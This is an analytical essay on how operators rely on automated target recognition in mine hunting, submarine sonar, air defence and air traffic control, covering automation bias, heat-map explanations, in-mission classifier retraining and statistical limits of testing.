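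A mine-hunting survey produces far more images than an operator can study carefully, but the operator can look at any one of them. Navies can therefore divide the work between software and operators. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tested several ways of doing this on images from a real mine search at sea, measuring how well each recognised objects for a given amount of human effort. They argued that navies could adopt such arrangements at little cost and gain significantly.

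The images can be divided by difficulty. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, Tellez (2019) took sonar images from exercises off the Belgian coast and mapped how complicated the seabed was in each area. The map determined which images went to the operator and which to the computer. *Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), by the same researcher, also grouped the images by resolution, from pixels under 5 cm to pixels over 10 cm. Both papers conclude that the algorithms work best as an extension of the operator. Like Shaya's rule for radar angles, the method depends on a property that someone can measure before classification.

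Software can also discard unpromising images before a person sees them. R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* describes an experiment in which people viewed 3,400 small sonar images for a fifth of a second each, about eleven minutes in all, while electrodes recorded whether their brains responded to anything of interest. Everyone did better on images that an algorithm had screened than on the full set, and some did better than the algorithm alone. But if the algorithm discards an image of a mine, the viewer never sees it.

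Screening software should therefore err toward false alarms rather than misses. Chacko and Grabert (2024), in *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images*, compared a network with an experienced operator. The network needed a fraction of a second per image but raised more false alarms, which an operator could remove by examining only the flagged images. The comparison was small, and a network's balance of false alarms and misses could change on another seabed.

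### What a heat map lets an operator check

Developers have tried to make a network's label easier to judge by adding a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery* argues that these explanations let users validate predictions by eye.

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested how different amounts of help affected operators classifying objects in synthetic aperture sonar images from mine hunting. The help ranged from none to a neural network's label with a heat map. The conference version, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures as correct classifications, false alarms, time taken and the operators' opinions. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and made operators slower, but half of the operators saw some use in them.

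A likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of the image the network used, while the operator needs to know whether the label is right. Suppose a network labels a rock as a mine, and the map highlights the rock and its shadow. The map could look the same if the object were a mine, so the operator still has to judge the shape, which he could have done from the sonar image alone. If the map highlights empty sand, he has a good reason to doubt the label. But the label could still be right, because a network can use the wrong evidence and be correct, as Shaya's background-only networks usually were on MSTAR.

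Heat maps are more useful to developers than to operators, because developers have thousands of images and know the correct labels. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used them in 2018 on a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR, and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. Arhant (2024), in *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, likewise presents them as a way to find biases in networks that map the seabed. Such a bias appears as a pattern over many images, so an operator with one image and a few seconds can't see it, but he could benefit if the developers corrected it before he used the system.

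### SensorMAX and retraining during a mission

Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX does the most to shorten the time between a new sound and a new model. The company and the US Navy tested it against submarines in July 2026 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise off Hawaii. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that transmit what they pick up by radio, and SensorMAX analysed the sound to help the crews identify targets. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the system lets a crew manage up to eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

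Lockheed Martin's product page, *SensorMAX*, describes a large general model of "spectral energy" and small classifiers, each under a megabyte. When the crew meets a new sound, operators label it, retrain the classifier on it and send the update to the helicopter by encrypted radio. The company says retraining takes under five minutes. In *Putting the Artisan's Brain in a Box* (Laird, 2026), two of the developers said that in 2024 a helicopter had to land for an update and the cycle took 37 minutes. By RIMPAC they were retraining two or three times in a four-hour flight, and they said performance improved during the flight.

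All of these figures come from the maker, which paid for the development itself. The most specific performance claim is in Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, a report for Janes. A Lockheed Martin engineer said that in a first trial against a standard training target, held before RIMPAC, the system cut seven and a half minutes from initial detection, when the company had hoped for five. He did not say how long detection had taken without the system, how many trials were run, or how often it raised false alarms. As the carriers' Torpedo Warning System showed, success against an expected target is weak evidence of how often a system will raise false alerts among other ships.

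No independent results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the system is as good as its makers believe. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* and the defence writer Peck both attribute the performance figures to the company. The navy may have its own measurements, but according to Fabey, its officials are not discussing immediate plans for new submarine-hunting technology.

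It is also unclear what testing a model can have had if it is only minutes old. A computer could quickly run the new classifier over a library of old recordings to check that it still recognises them. Laird describes labelling, retraining and transmission but does not mention such a test, though the company may well do one.

Testing the new class is harder, because the only recordings of the target may come from that day's encounter. If the developers train on some of those clips and test on the rest, they repeat the mistake that gave VTUAD its 89%. The score would show that the classifier recognises this submarine in this water through these sonobuoys. That may be all the crew needs for the next hour, but it would be weak evidence that the classifier could recognise the same submarine a month later, or another submarine of its class.

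Retraining on one encounter could also cause the error that Shaya found with partly complete training sets. If the new submarine is the only class with recordings from that day, the classifier might learn to associate the day's background noise with the submarine and report other vessels as submarines. Nobody has shown that SensorMAX does this, and the developers could guard against it by adding other sounds from the same day. A false-alarm test would need many hours near other ships, which a five-minute update does not allow.

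The process also depends on people noticing and labelling the new sound correctly. New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026* says operators send sounds the system can't classify to a ground station for analysis. If the classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar submarine as a merchant ship, the sound might never be sent there. If an operator labels a fishing boat as a submarine, retraining will spread the mistake to every helicopter that receives the update. The organisers of an exercise know where the submarine was and can correct the label afterwards, but on a real patrol there may be nobody who knows. The developers told Laird that they began the project because the navy's most experienced sonar operators are retiring, and those are the people best able to catch a wrong label.

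## How operators rely on the software

An operator who can't check a label still has to decide how much weight to give it. Psychologists divide this decision into compliance, which means acting when the software gives a warning, and reliance, which means not acting when it gives none. An air-defence crew complies when it fires at a track because the software labels it a missile. A mine hunter relies when scrolling past a stretch of seabed because the software has marked nothing there.

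Operators can rely on the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The opposite error, disuse, is ignoring software that would have helped. Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth, in *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, describe distrust as a major obstacle to sonar operators' use of artificial intelligence, so navies have reason to worry about disuse as well as blind acceptance.

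### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

On a simple account, false alarms reduce an operator's compliance, meaning his readiness to respond to an alarm, and misses reduce his reliance, meaning his readiness to assume the area is empty when there is no alarm. After enough wasted checks on false alarms, he may respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If he discovers a miss, he keeps searching for himself even when the software reports nothing.

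In practice, relying on the software's warnings and relying on their absence are harder to separate. An operator who has stopped believing the warnings may go back to checking all the raw data, and then he no longer takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is there. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because the software draws a box on the screen and the operator looks inside it. He notices a miss only if he finds the object himself.

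Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a simulated mine-detection aid with two settings. Half of the sonar images contained a mine. The aid classified 83% of the images correctly at either setting, and the settings differed only in the kind of mistake it made.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a mine that the aid flagged | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
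| Empty images that the aid flagged | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Chance that a flagged image contained a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an unflagged image contained a mine | 20% | 12% |

With the second setting, an operator should give each flag slightly less weight and worry slightly less about the unflagged images. He cannot work out either adjustment from the overall figure of 83%.

Mines are much rarer at sea, so most flags there are false, as with rare hostile tracks. If one image in 100 contained a mine, a flag would be right about 6% of the time at the first setting and 4% at the second. Navies still tend to prefer settings like the second, because a missed mine can sink a ship.

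### Two imperfect detectors

Like the software, the operator can miss a mine or report one that isn't there, so researchers often treat the two as detectors looking at the same scene. Each rates how mine-like an image is and reports a mine if the rating passes a threshold. Ratings are higher on average when there is a mine, but they vary from image to image. Sensitivity is the difference between the average ratings with and without a mine, divided by the typical variation. As in a radar detector, moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms but doesn't change the sensitivity.

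A detector with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold is right about 84% of the time when half the images contain mines. Two such detectors can do better together, provided that their mistakes are independent:

sensitivity of the pair = √(operator's sensitivity² + software's sensitivity²) = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

That corresponds to about 92% correct. The operator could achieve it only if he knew how strong the software's evidence was for each image. If the software only flags an image or leaves it alone, he can still demand less evidence of his own for flagged images and more for unflagged ones. With the error rates in the table and an operator whose sensitivity is 2, the best possible result is about 90% correct at either setting.

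In one experiment, 70 students at Dalhousie University in Canada looked for artificial mines that researchers had inserted into images of the seabed. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without the software aid, 81% with the aid at its first setting and 82% at its second. They would have scored 83% by agreeing with the aid every time.

The lack of improvement matters more than the small differences between these scores. Knocton and colleagues found that the students' sensitivity was significantly lower with the second setting than in their later unaided session, and not significantly different with the first. The 90% is an upper limit because it assumes that students and software erred on different images and that every student combined the evidence perfectly. The students were also beginners and received no feedback during the test, so they had little chance to learn when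 the software was wrong. Still, they gained no measurable benefit from software that was as good at detection as they were.

Outside the laboratory, the ceiling itself may be lower, because a rock shaped like a mine may fool both the software and the person.

### Telling operators how often the software is wrong

One possible remedy is to tell operators the error rates. Knocton and colleagues told one group of students the aid's false-alarm rate before each aided session and left the other group to work it out. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, although mines were equally common in both sessions. The informed group's threshold for reporting mines stayed almost the same.

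The informed students also reported more trust in the aid, but they were no better at detecting mines. More trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the aid too little. The threshold measure combines flagged and unflagged images, so a steady overall threshold could mean either that the informed students weighed each flag sensibly or that they paid less attention to the flags.

In a 2023 experiment at the same university, 50 students received advice from both an aid and a human "co-commander", whose answers the researchers had scripted. For each of 340 images, the students recorded a first impression, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The aid was wrong on about 31% of the images. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of images and misses on 5.6%, and for the other group these rates were reversed.

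Trust in the aid fell by a similar amount in both groups as the experiment went on. However, students whose aid raised few false alarms trusted the co-commander more, and their confidence in themselves grew. They may have spotted mines that the aid had missed and given themselves and the co-commander the credit. Students in the other group had no feedback to show them that a flag was false, so they may have taken many false alarms for real mines. The cry-wolf effect depends on people learning that alarms were false, and a sonar operator may never learn this.

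In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used a simulated combat identification aid to study the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability to its users. Like IFF, the aid could identify friends with working transponders but returned "unknown" for everyone else. Participants who knew the reliability of the "unknown" response relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

Experienced operators also respond to information about the software's reliability. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts marked targets in scenes containing 10 to 18 objects, and in half of the sessions red rectangles showed the software's suggestions. The researchers told them what share of the rectangles contained real targets.

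| Share of the software's suggestions that were right | Targets found with software | Targets found without | False alarms with software | False alarms without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

Each row compares matched sets of images, so the scores without software differ between rows. With the best aid, the analysts found more targets but also marked more harmless objects. With the worst aid, they found fewer targets and marked fewer harmless objects. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from harmless objects, did not change significantly in any condition, so the software had changed only how willing they were to call something a target.

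A poor aid can do harm even when experts know it is poor. In the last row, the experts found 14 percentage points fewer targets than they had on similar images with no aid. They also raised fewer false alarms, but whether that made up for the missed targets would depend on the mission. Setter and colleagues suggest that software should instead show a confidence level for each object, so that analysts could lower their threshold only where the evidence is strong.

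### Trained operators searching the seabed

Most of these findings come from students, and professional operators might use an aid better. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 American service members formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. The images came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. Each search contained five targets of the main type and five of other types.

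In the aided searches, the software drew dashed circles around objects that might be main targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its rates for both errors, which are secret, matched those of the equipment now in service. Every participant completed four searches during about 24 hours awake, one of them without the software. The unaided search was always in the morning or early evening, when the participants were still alert.

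While they were alert, the operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, and their false alarms were about the same. Searches took an average of 103 minutes with the software and 89 without it, though the evidence for a real difference in time was weak. Each search had only five main targets, so one target changed an operator's score by 20 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The experiment does not support the idea that training alone lets operators get more out of this kind of aid.

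Over the three aided searches, the trained operators accepted between 21% and 27% of the software's false circles and rejected between 17% and 22% of the correct ones. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonably well calibrated. That fairly describes the operators' average behaviour, since they neither accepted everything nor ignored the software, but they still rejected about one in five of the real targets it had found.

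Staying awake all night did not reduce the share of targets the operators found, which was still 78% the next morning, but it raised their average confidence in their false alarms from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their correct detections did not change. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

The operators' trust in the software also fell, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the software behaved the same way throughout and they kept accepting and rejecting its circles at similar rates. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for recording what operators do. The results also don't establish that the software protected operators from fatigue, because nobody searched without it while tired, and operators in an earlier study by the same group had kept up their performance overnight with no aid.

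An operator at sea may go through an entire survey and find no threat, whereas in these experiments the students saw a mine in every second image and the service members had ten targets in each search. People tend to stop looking sooner when targets are rare. They may also stop once they have found one object, or assume that the software has marked everything worth marking. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often operators at sea miss something the software has missed.

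### Tracking errors that nobody corrected

An experiment shows that people and software can track targets much better together than either can alone. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, asked eight people, five of them in the military, to follow up to eight moving targets for 20 minutes at a time. New positions arrived every 40 seconds, mixed with about six false signals. Participants could update each target by hand or assign it to an automatic tracker. They knew that the tracker's reliability varied, but not how reliable it would be on a given run.

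When the tracker was useless, participants followed 66% of the targets. With trackers that could have followed about 53%, 70% and 78% of the targets, the person and the tracker together followed 80%, 89% and 92%. In this task the software took over part of the work instead of giving a second opinion on all of it. When it lost a target, it marked the symbol with a cross, so the participant knew where to step in.

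The tracker gave no such sign when it attached a symbol to the wrong signal. This happened mostly when two targets passed close together, as when aircraft converge and their tracks swap. Four of the participants used the tracker heavily. In the scenario with the most close passes, they left the tracker's wrong matches uncorrected on 1.3% of targets when it was least reliable and 10.9% when it was most reliable. For the four lighter users, the figure rose from 0.2% to 2.3%.

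The wider search area that made the tracker more reliable also made wrong matches more likely, and heavy users gave it more targets, which created more chances for error. Participants had time to catch these mistakes, since with the best tracker they made their last action, on average, less than 20 seconds into each 40-second period. A swap often left a strange kink in the target's path, and a score on the screen showed how well the tracker was performing. McFadden and colleagues concluded that participants had paid too little attention to a tracker they considered reliable.

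In a second experiment, 20 people, only two of them military, saw no score during the test. The tracker could follow about 89% of targets at one setting and 60% at the other, yet 17 of the 20 used it about as much at either setting. This may have been reasonable, because even a mediocre tracker saved work and participants could recover lost targets by hand. The result shows that people may keep using software for its convenience after it becomes less reliable. An operator managing forty tracks has more reason to do this than a participant managing eight.

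### Hawley's argument about monitoring

Patriot crews had much less to do by hand than these participants. Hawley, who studied the crews' role after the 2003 shootdowns, argues that the designers automated whatever they could and left the crew to supervise the rest, without asking whether people could do that job. The crew's main job was to notice the rare occasions when the software was wrong.

People are bad at supervising software like this for several reasons. Their attention drifts when hardly anything happens for hours. Operators who seldom identify aircraft themselves also lose the skill needed to overrule the software, or never acquire it. And if the software is nearly always right, operators learn to agree with it. When it is wrong, they may have less than a minute to recognise the error. If they can't do so, the system is in effect fully automatic.

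Experiments on attention support the first part of this argument. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes the view of the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes lapses more likely by turning active controllers into monitors, however good the display. In one of the group's experiments, people detected fewer threat warnings as a simulated drone task went on, although it lasted only 32 minutes, much less than a Patriot crew's shift. The service members in the seabed experiment kept up their performance overnight, but they were actively searching images and expected to find targets.

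Hawley's remedy is partly a different kind of training. The Army had relied on drills, in which crews rehearsed a fixed sequence of actions until they could carry it out quickly. This prepares them well for an attack that matches the drill. Hawley wants crews to practise judgement in varied and realistic situations, learn where the software is weak, and get feedback on their decisions. They would need enough time in the job to become experts, and the Army would have to test both their knowledge of the steps and their ability to handle unfamiliar situations. He also wants designers to reconsider which tasks to give operators, since training can't make anyone attentive indefinitely.

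Feedback may help with attention as well as skill, but the evidence is mixed. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports three experiments in which some participants were regularly told how well they were doing. The feedback clearly reduced the usual decline in attention in the first two experiments but had no effect in the third. A real crew gets little feedback on quiet days because there are no known targets to score them against, so feedback would have to come from practice with simulated attacks and simulated errors.

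Hawley's case rests on detailed knowledge of one system, two accidents and general findings about attention. It does not include a controlled comparison between crews who trained his way and crews who drilled. Training people to doubt the software is also risky, because a crew that hesitates over every label might save a friendly aircraft but lose the battery to a real missile. Hawley would answer that experts can tell a friendly aircraft from a missile more quickly, which is plausible but difficult to prove with so few engagements.

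### Patriot and Aegis

If training and habits matter as much as Hawley believes, two organisations with similar technology should get different results. In a 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can detect, track and engage targets with little human action.

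In CSET's account, the Army relied heavily on Patriot's automatic operation and expected people to step in if something went wrong. The Navy kept its crews more involved. Its officers set rules in advance for what Aegis may do automatically against particular kinds of threat, and adapt them to the ship's situation. An officer who has helped write the rules has thought about which tracks they might apply to by mistake, while a Patriot operator, who receives labels from rules written by engineers, may never have considered the question.

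The comparison makes it plausible that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias without changing the software. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because Patriot crews have to defend against ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes, and a ship has a larger crew with more senior officers close at hand. There are also too few shootdowns of friendly or civil aircraft to compare rates.

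The Navy's closer human involvement also did not prevent the errors on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*, both of which had Aegis. On *Vincennes*, more trust in the computer might have saved the airliner. *Gettysburg* better fits CSET's and Hawley's emphasis on preparation, because its crew had practised little with the rest of the strike group.

### Whether explanations would help

Many designers hope that operators will rely on software more sensibly if it explains its output. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) make this case for ships with few or no people aboard in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. They argue that an operator on shore who understands what the ship is doing and why can adjust his trust and take over in time, and that after an accident it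 is clearer who was responsible.

One proposed system would display the risk of collision and trace the software's advice to the relevant rule of navigation. It would also estimate how busy the operator was and adjust the amount of explanation, since too much detail could overload him. These ideas are sensible, but they are still a proposal, and the case for them depends on how people respond to explanations.

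*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students. On each of 200 trials, software recommended one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, and its advice was right 75% of the time. In half of the trials, the students also saw how the software had reached its recommendation, including the factors it had considered, such as rain, and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the software more.

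The experiment also tested Setter and colleagues' suggestion for radar images. About half of the students saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, and their overall results didn't improve. The paper cites an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots with a confidence display were less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on the aircraft. But many of those pilots rejected the advice whenever confidence was low, even when it was right.

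Explanations can also make automation bias worse. The same paper describes two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in which more explanation made people more inclined to agree with the software. They became better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people who received more explanation accepted more bad advice and were worse at telling it from good advice. A detailed explanation can look convincing to someone who doesn't have time to examine it.

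Air traffic controllers are better placed to examine such software. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed British controllers two programs directing simulated traffic. One, a rule-based program called Hawk, highlighted the aircraft that had influenced each instruction. The other, Falcon, planned routes for many aircraft at once and displayed its plans. The controllers commented aloud as they watched.

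The highlighting let the controllers find specific faults. In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, and the controllers judged it had never been relevant. They also could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's plans showed more, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret".

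Seeing a program's reasons did not automatically make the controllers trust it. They became more negative about a program when it repeatedly failed to do what a competent controller would have done, even if its instructions were safe. This is a good outcome if the programs were performing below standard, since the explanations had helped the controllers judge them. The findings are preliminary because they come from comments rather than measured decisions, and the paper doesn't say how many controllers took part.

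In both studies, people had something to compare the explanation with. The students could see the vehicles' fuel use and the weather symbols on their screens, and the controllers knew from long experience what a good instruction looked like. No one in either study was asked to judge whether the positions on the screen were correct.

An explanation based on the same faulty data can make an error more persuasive. The misaligned launcher near Tehran could have displayed an explanation, consistent with its software's data, that an aircraft was approaching from the south-west. On *Gettysburg*, the system could have shown that it had received no IFF reply from the track. These explanations would have strengthened each crew's belief in an attack. A notice that the launcher had moved since its last alignment, or that the ship's IFF equipment was dropping replies, would have given the crew a reason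 to doubt the track.

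## How reliance can be justified without checking each reading

A notice that a launcher needs realigning comes from checking the equipment, not any one track. People rely on many instruments because of checks like this, without checking each reading. A nurse can't confirm a thermometer's reading by touch, but can reasonably trust it if somebody has compared the thermometer with a known temperature. Engineers and test teams make similar comparisons for radar and sonar, usually long before a crew has to act on a track. How far these comparisons justify the crew's reliance depends on how many were made and how closely the test conditions matched the ones the crew now faces.

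### Checks on the whole system

The most direct check is a trial against a target whose position the testers know. An aircraft carrying a satellite-navigation recorder flies a planned route, and engineers compare its recorded positions with the radar's tracks. They can measure how often the radar detected the aircraft, how large the position errors were and how long the software took to start a track. Such a trial covers everything from the antenna to the display, so it can expose faults that nobody suspected. But the trial tests only that kind of aircraft, at those heights and in that weather.

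Trials are occasional, and equipment can drift out of adjustment between them. Engineers can watch for this with a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar wave straight back where it came from. They put it at a surveyed spot, and its size determines how strong the echo should be:

apparent area = 4π × (edge length)⁴ ÷ (3 × wavelength²)

At a wavelength of 10 cm, a corner reflector with 1 m edges has a radar cross-section of about 420 square metres. If its symbol appears in the wrong direction, the radar is misaligned. This check could have exposed the 105-degree error of the launcher near Tehran. If the echo is only half as strong as last month, the radar has lost half its power or sensitivity, a loss that a synthetic display would not show. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, the radar will now detect a given aircraft only out to 84%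 of the old range.

A reflector stands still, so a filter that removes slow objects will remove it too. Engineers can instead use a transponder that returns the pulse with a small frequency shift, as a moving aircraft would. Either device tests the radar in only one direction and at one distance, and its echo is much cleaner than that of a small drone among the waves.

Engineers can also inject artificial echoes into the receiver to simulate a hundred missiles at once, which no trial could stage. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the American radars that watch for ballistic missiles, records that engineers had installed a target test generator at each site by May 1962. They also added a noise monitor, which can reveal jamming that a detector with a self-adjusting threshold would hide. Injected echoes don't pass through the antenna or the air, so they can't expose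 a damaged antenna. They also include only the complications their designers thought of.

Recorded data contain complications that test designers would otherwise have to think of. Engineers can play the same raw signal through two versions of the software, and any difference in the output must come from the software. However, a recording can't include what the sensor never picked up, and it can't respond to the operator. If he would have turned the ship to work out a contact's range, the recording still follows the old course.

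The remaining check is to monitor the system in service. Ravitz describes how American warships returning to Norfolk handed over their sonar tapes to analysts ashore, who confirmed the submarine detections that operators had logged and identified ones they had missed. Such a review can uncover misses in conditions that no test team chose. But the analysts rely on recordings from the ship's own hydrophones, so they also miss any submarine too quiet to register on the tape. Their findings also come too late to help on that voyage.

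### How many trials are enough

A run of successful trials does not prove that a system never fails. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run without a failure.

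| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At ten trials a day, the trials in the last row would take more than eight years. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the testers would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

One of the larger series of trials came from Soviet missile tests. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes a network of radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China. A missile climbing through the upper atmosphere disturbed the signals between them. In 1966 and 1967 the network detected 198 of 210 Soviet missile tests. Twelve misses in 210 tests suggest a miss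 rate between 3% and 10%.

The 198 detections included all ten 1967 tests of a weapon designed to go around the northern warning radars by entering orbit. That result is not conclusive, because a network that missed one such weapon in ten on average would still detect all ten about 35% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. Thirty thousand detections of one aircraft on one clear afternoon amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Strictly, the count starts again with each new version of the software and each time a classifier is retrained in the field. Engineers can carry over some of the old evidence if they can show that the change did not affect the relevant part, which is easier with written rules than with a neural network.

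Trials, however many, do not show how a system will perform in conditions that the testers left out. The Torpedo Warning System's last tests produced no false alerts, but they took place in water with almost no other ships. An enemy who knows which conditions were not tested has a reason to attack in them.

### A standard for air traffic control

Civil air traffic supplies far more data than military trials, because aircraft fly past the radars all day and many broadcast their own satellite-navigation positions. Regulators can therefore demand measured performance. Thompson, writing for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains that in theory one can derive the required data quality from the service that controllers provide, without specifying whether the data come from radar or another source.

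Under the *Surveillance data performance requirements* of the CAA, the British aviation regulator, providers of air navigation services must set requirements for accuracy, timeliness, availability, continuity and integrity. Availability is the share of time that data are there when needed, continuity is the likelihood that they keep coming without interruption, and integrity is freedom from undetected errors. Providers must measure the error in horizontal position and verify compliance using the system's output data. Testing only the antenna would miss errors introduced by the tracking software.

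The European standard is more specific. Alford summarises it for Airways New Zealand in *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*. The standard's first volume, dated 2023, sets requirements for surveillance that controllers use to keep aircraft 3 or 5 nautical miles (5.6 or 9.3 km) apart, and defines how to assess compliance. An equipment buyer can cite the standard in its call for bids, which obliges the supplier to meet it.

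Such a standard has to limit more than average performance. Suppose that for the 3-mile separation a provider requires typical position errors of no more than 300 m. If the errors of two aircraft are independent, the typical error in the distance between them is at most √2 × 300, or about 420 m. The required separation is about 13 times as large, so ordinary errors use up little of it. The danger comes from rare large errors that hardly change the average, such as those caused by a misaligned radar or two swapped tracks.

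Missed updates raise the same difficulty. If 97% of updates arrive and misses are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.03³, or 27 in a million. That would happen about 19 times in 1,000 hours of flight. Each time, the aircraft would go 20 seconds without a new position, and at 250 m per second it would cover 5 km, nearly the whole separation. Real misses tend to cluster, for example when a turning aircraft's wing blocks its transponder, so long gaps would be more frequent. A provider therefore needs separate limits for long gaps and for large errors.

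Verifying those limits takes a lot of traffic, but a busy region produces enough in days. To show that large errors affect fewer than one update in a million, the provider needs three million updates without a large error, or about 4,200 hours of flight. The aircraft's broadcast positions can serve as the reference, provided that the surveillance system doesn't use those broadcasts itself.

### The submarine force's sonar upgrades

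Navies can't observe thousands of enemy submarines a day, so they rely more on recordings. In the mid-1990s, the American navy concluded that its submarines had lost their acoustic advantage over the newest Soviet-designed boats. *The A-RCI Process* (Johnson, 2004) reports that a conventional replacement for their sonar would have cost billions of dollars and taken 12 years or more. The navy instead set up Acoustic Rapid Commercial-Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI), which connected ordinary commercial computers to the submarines' hydrophones and released new software every year.

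According to the National Academies' *Lessons of the Advanced Rapid COTS Insertion Process*, experience at sea had suggested that the existing sonars were performing below expectations. The programme therefore relied heavily on data collected at sea. Jacobus, Yan and Barrett (2002), in *Information Management*, describe how a new algorithm reached a submarine. Engineers surveyed research programmes for promising candidates, then ran the more mature ones on the same recordings from submarine exercises and scored them by the same measures. Peer reviewers chose which went forward. The engineers built these into a complete system, replayed recordings through it and had fleet representatives try it before a final test at sea.

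Jacobus and colleagues worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the programme's independent tests. In their experience, synthetic data did little to uncover problems or predict how a sonar algorithm would perform in the fleet. This is a good reason to prefer recordings to injected signals. They judged the related software that locates contacts partly by how far its estimates were from the true position and whether the uncertainty it reported was correct.

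The process was fast. Work on the 1999 version, with more than a million lines of code, began in January. Laboratory evaluation ended in July, a sea test followed in November, and USS *Memphis* deployed with the software the next summer. Johnson, who had managed the programme, credits it with a sevenfold increase in the performance of submarines' towed arrays. The navy official he quotes was more cautious, saying that early reports suggested "up to" a sevenfold increase in tracking range.

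Independent evidence of improvement took much longer. The navy's main measure was the time an operator needed to notice a submarine once its signal was available for display. Khoury, Clutter and Lillard (2015), in *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*, report that tests at sea had never shown a statistically significant gain over a decade of upgrades. The navy had never compared two versions in the same test, so differences in the water or the target could hide any difference in the software.

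Khoury and colleagues planned a laboratory test that removed this problem. Fleet operators watched recorded encounters between submarines, processed with either the 2009 or the 2011 version. The recordings held the raw signal from each hydrophone, so both versions could process the same sound. Of the 120 runs, 72 used the 2011 version. Some of the recordings contained no submarine. When an operator never found a submarine that was present, the analysis treated the length of the recording as a minimum detection time.

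The median detection time was 46% shorter with the newer version of the software. The 80% confidence interval is wide, working out to roughly 30% to 58%, but even a 30% reduction would be useful. The improvement held for loud and quiet submarines and for both nuclear and diesel-electric ones. Each step up a 20-point scale of operator experience also cut the time by about 7%, so the new software had about the same effect as eight steps of experience.

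This test presented one array at a time, while a crew at sea has to watch several at once. Khoury and colleagues also don't report how often operators called out a submarine on the empty recordings, so it's unclear from the article whether faster detection came with more false alarms.

A sonar can outperform its previous version and still not be good enough. In a classified report of November 2012, DOT&E concluded that the passive sonar was effective against older classes of submarines in some environments, but not in all environments or against modern threats. A crew deciding how much to trust an empty display needs this kind of result more than evidence that the software has improved.

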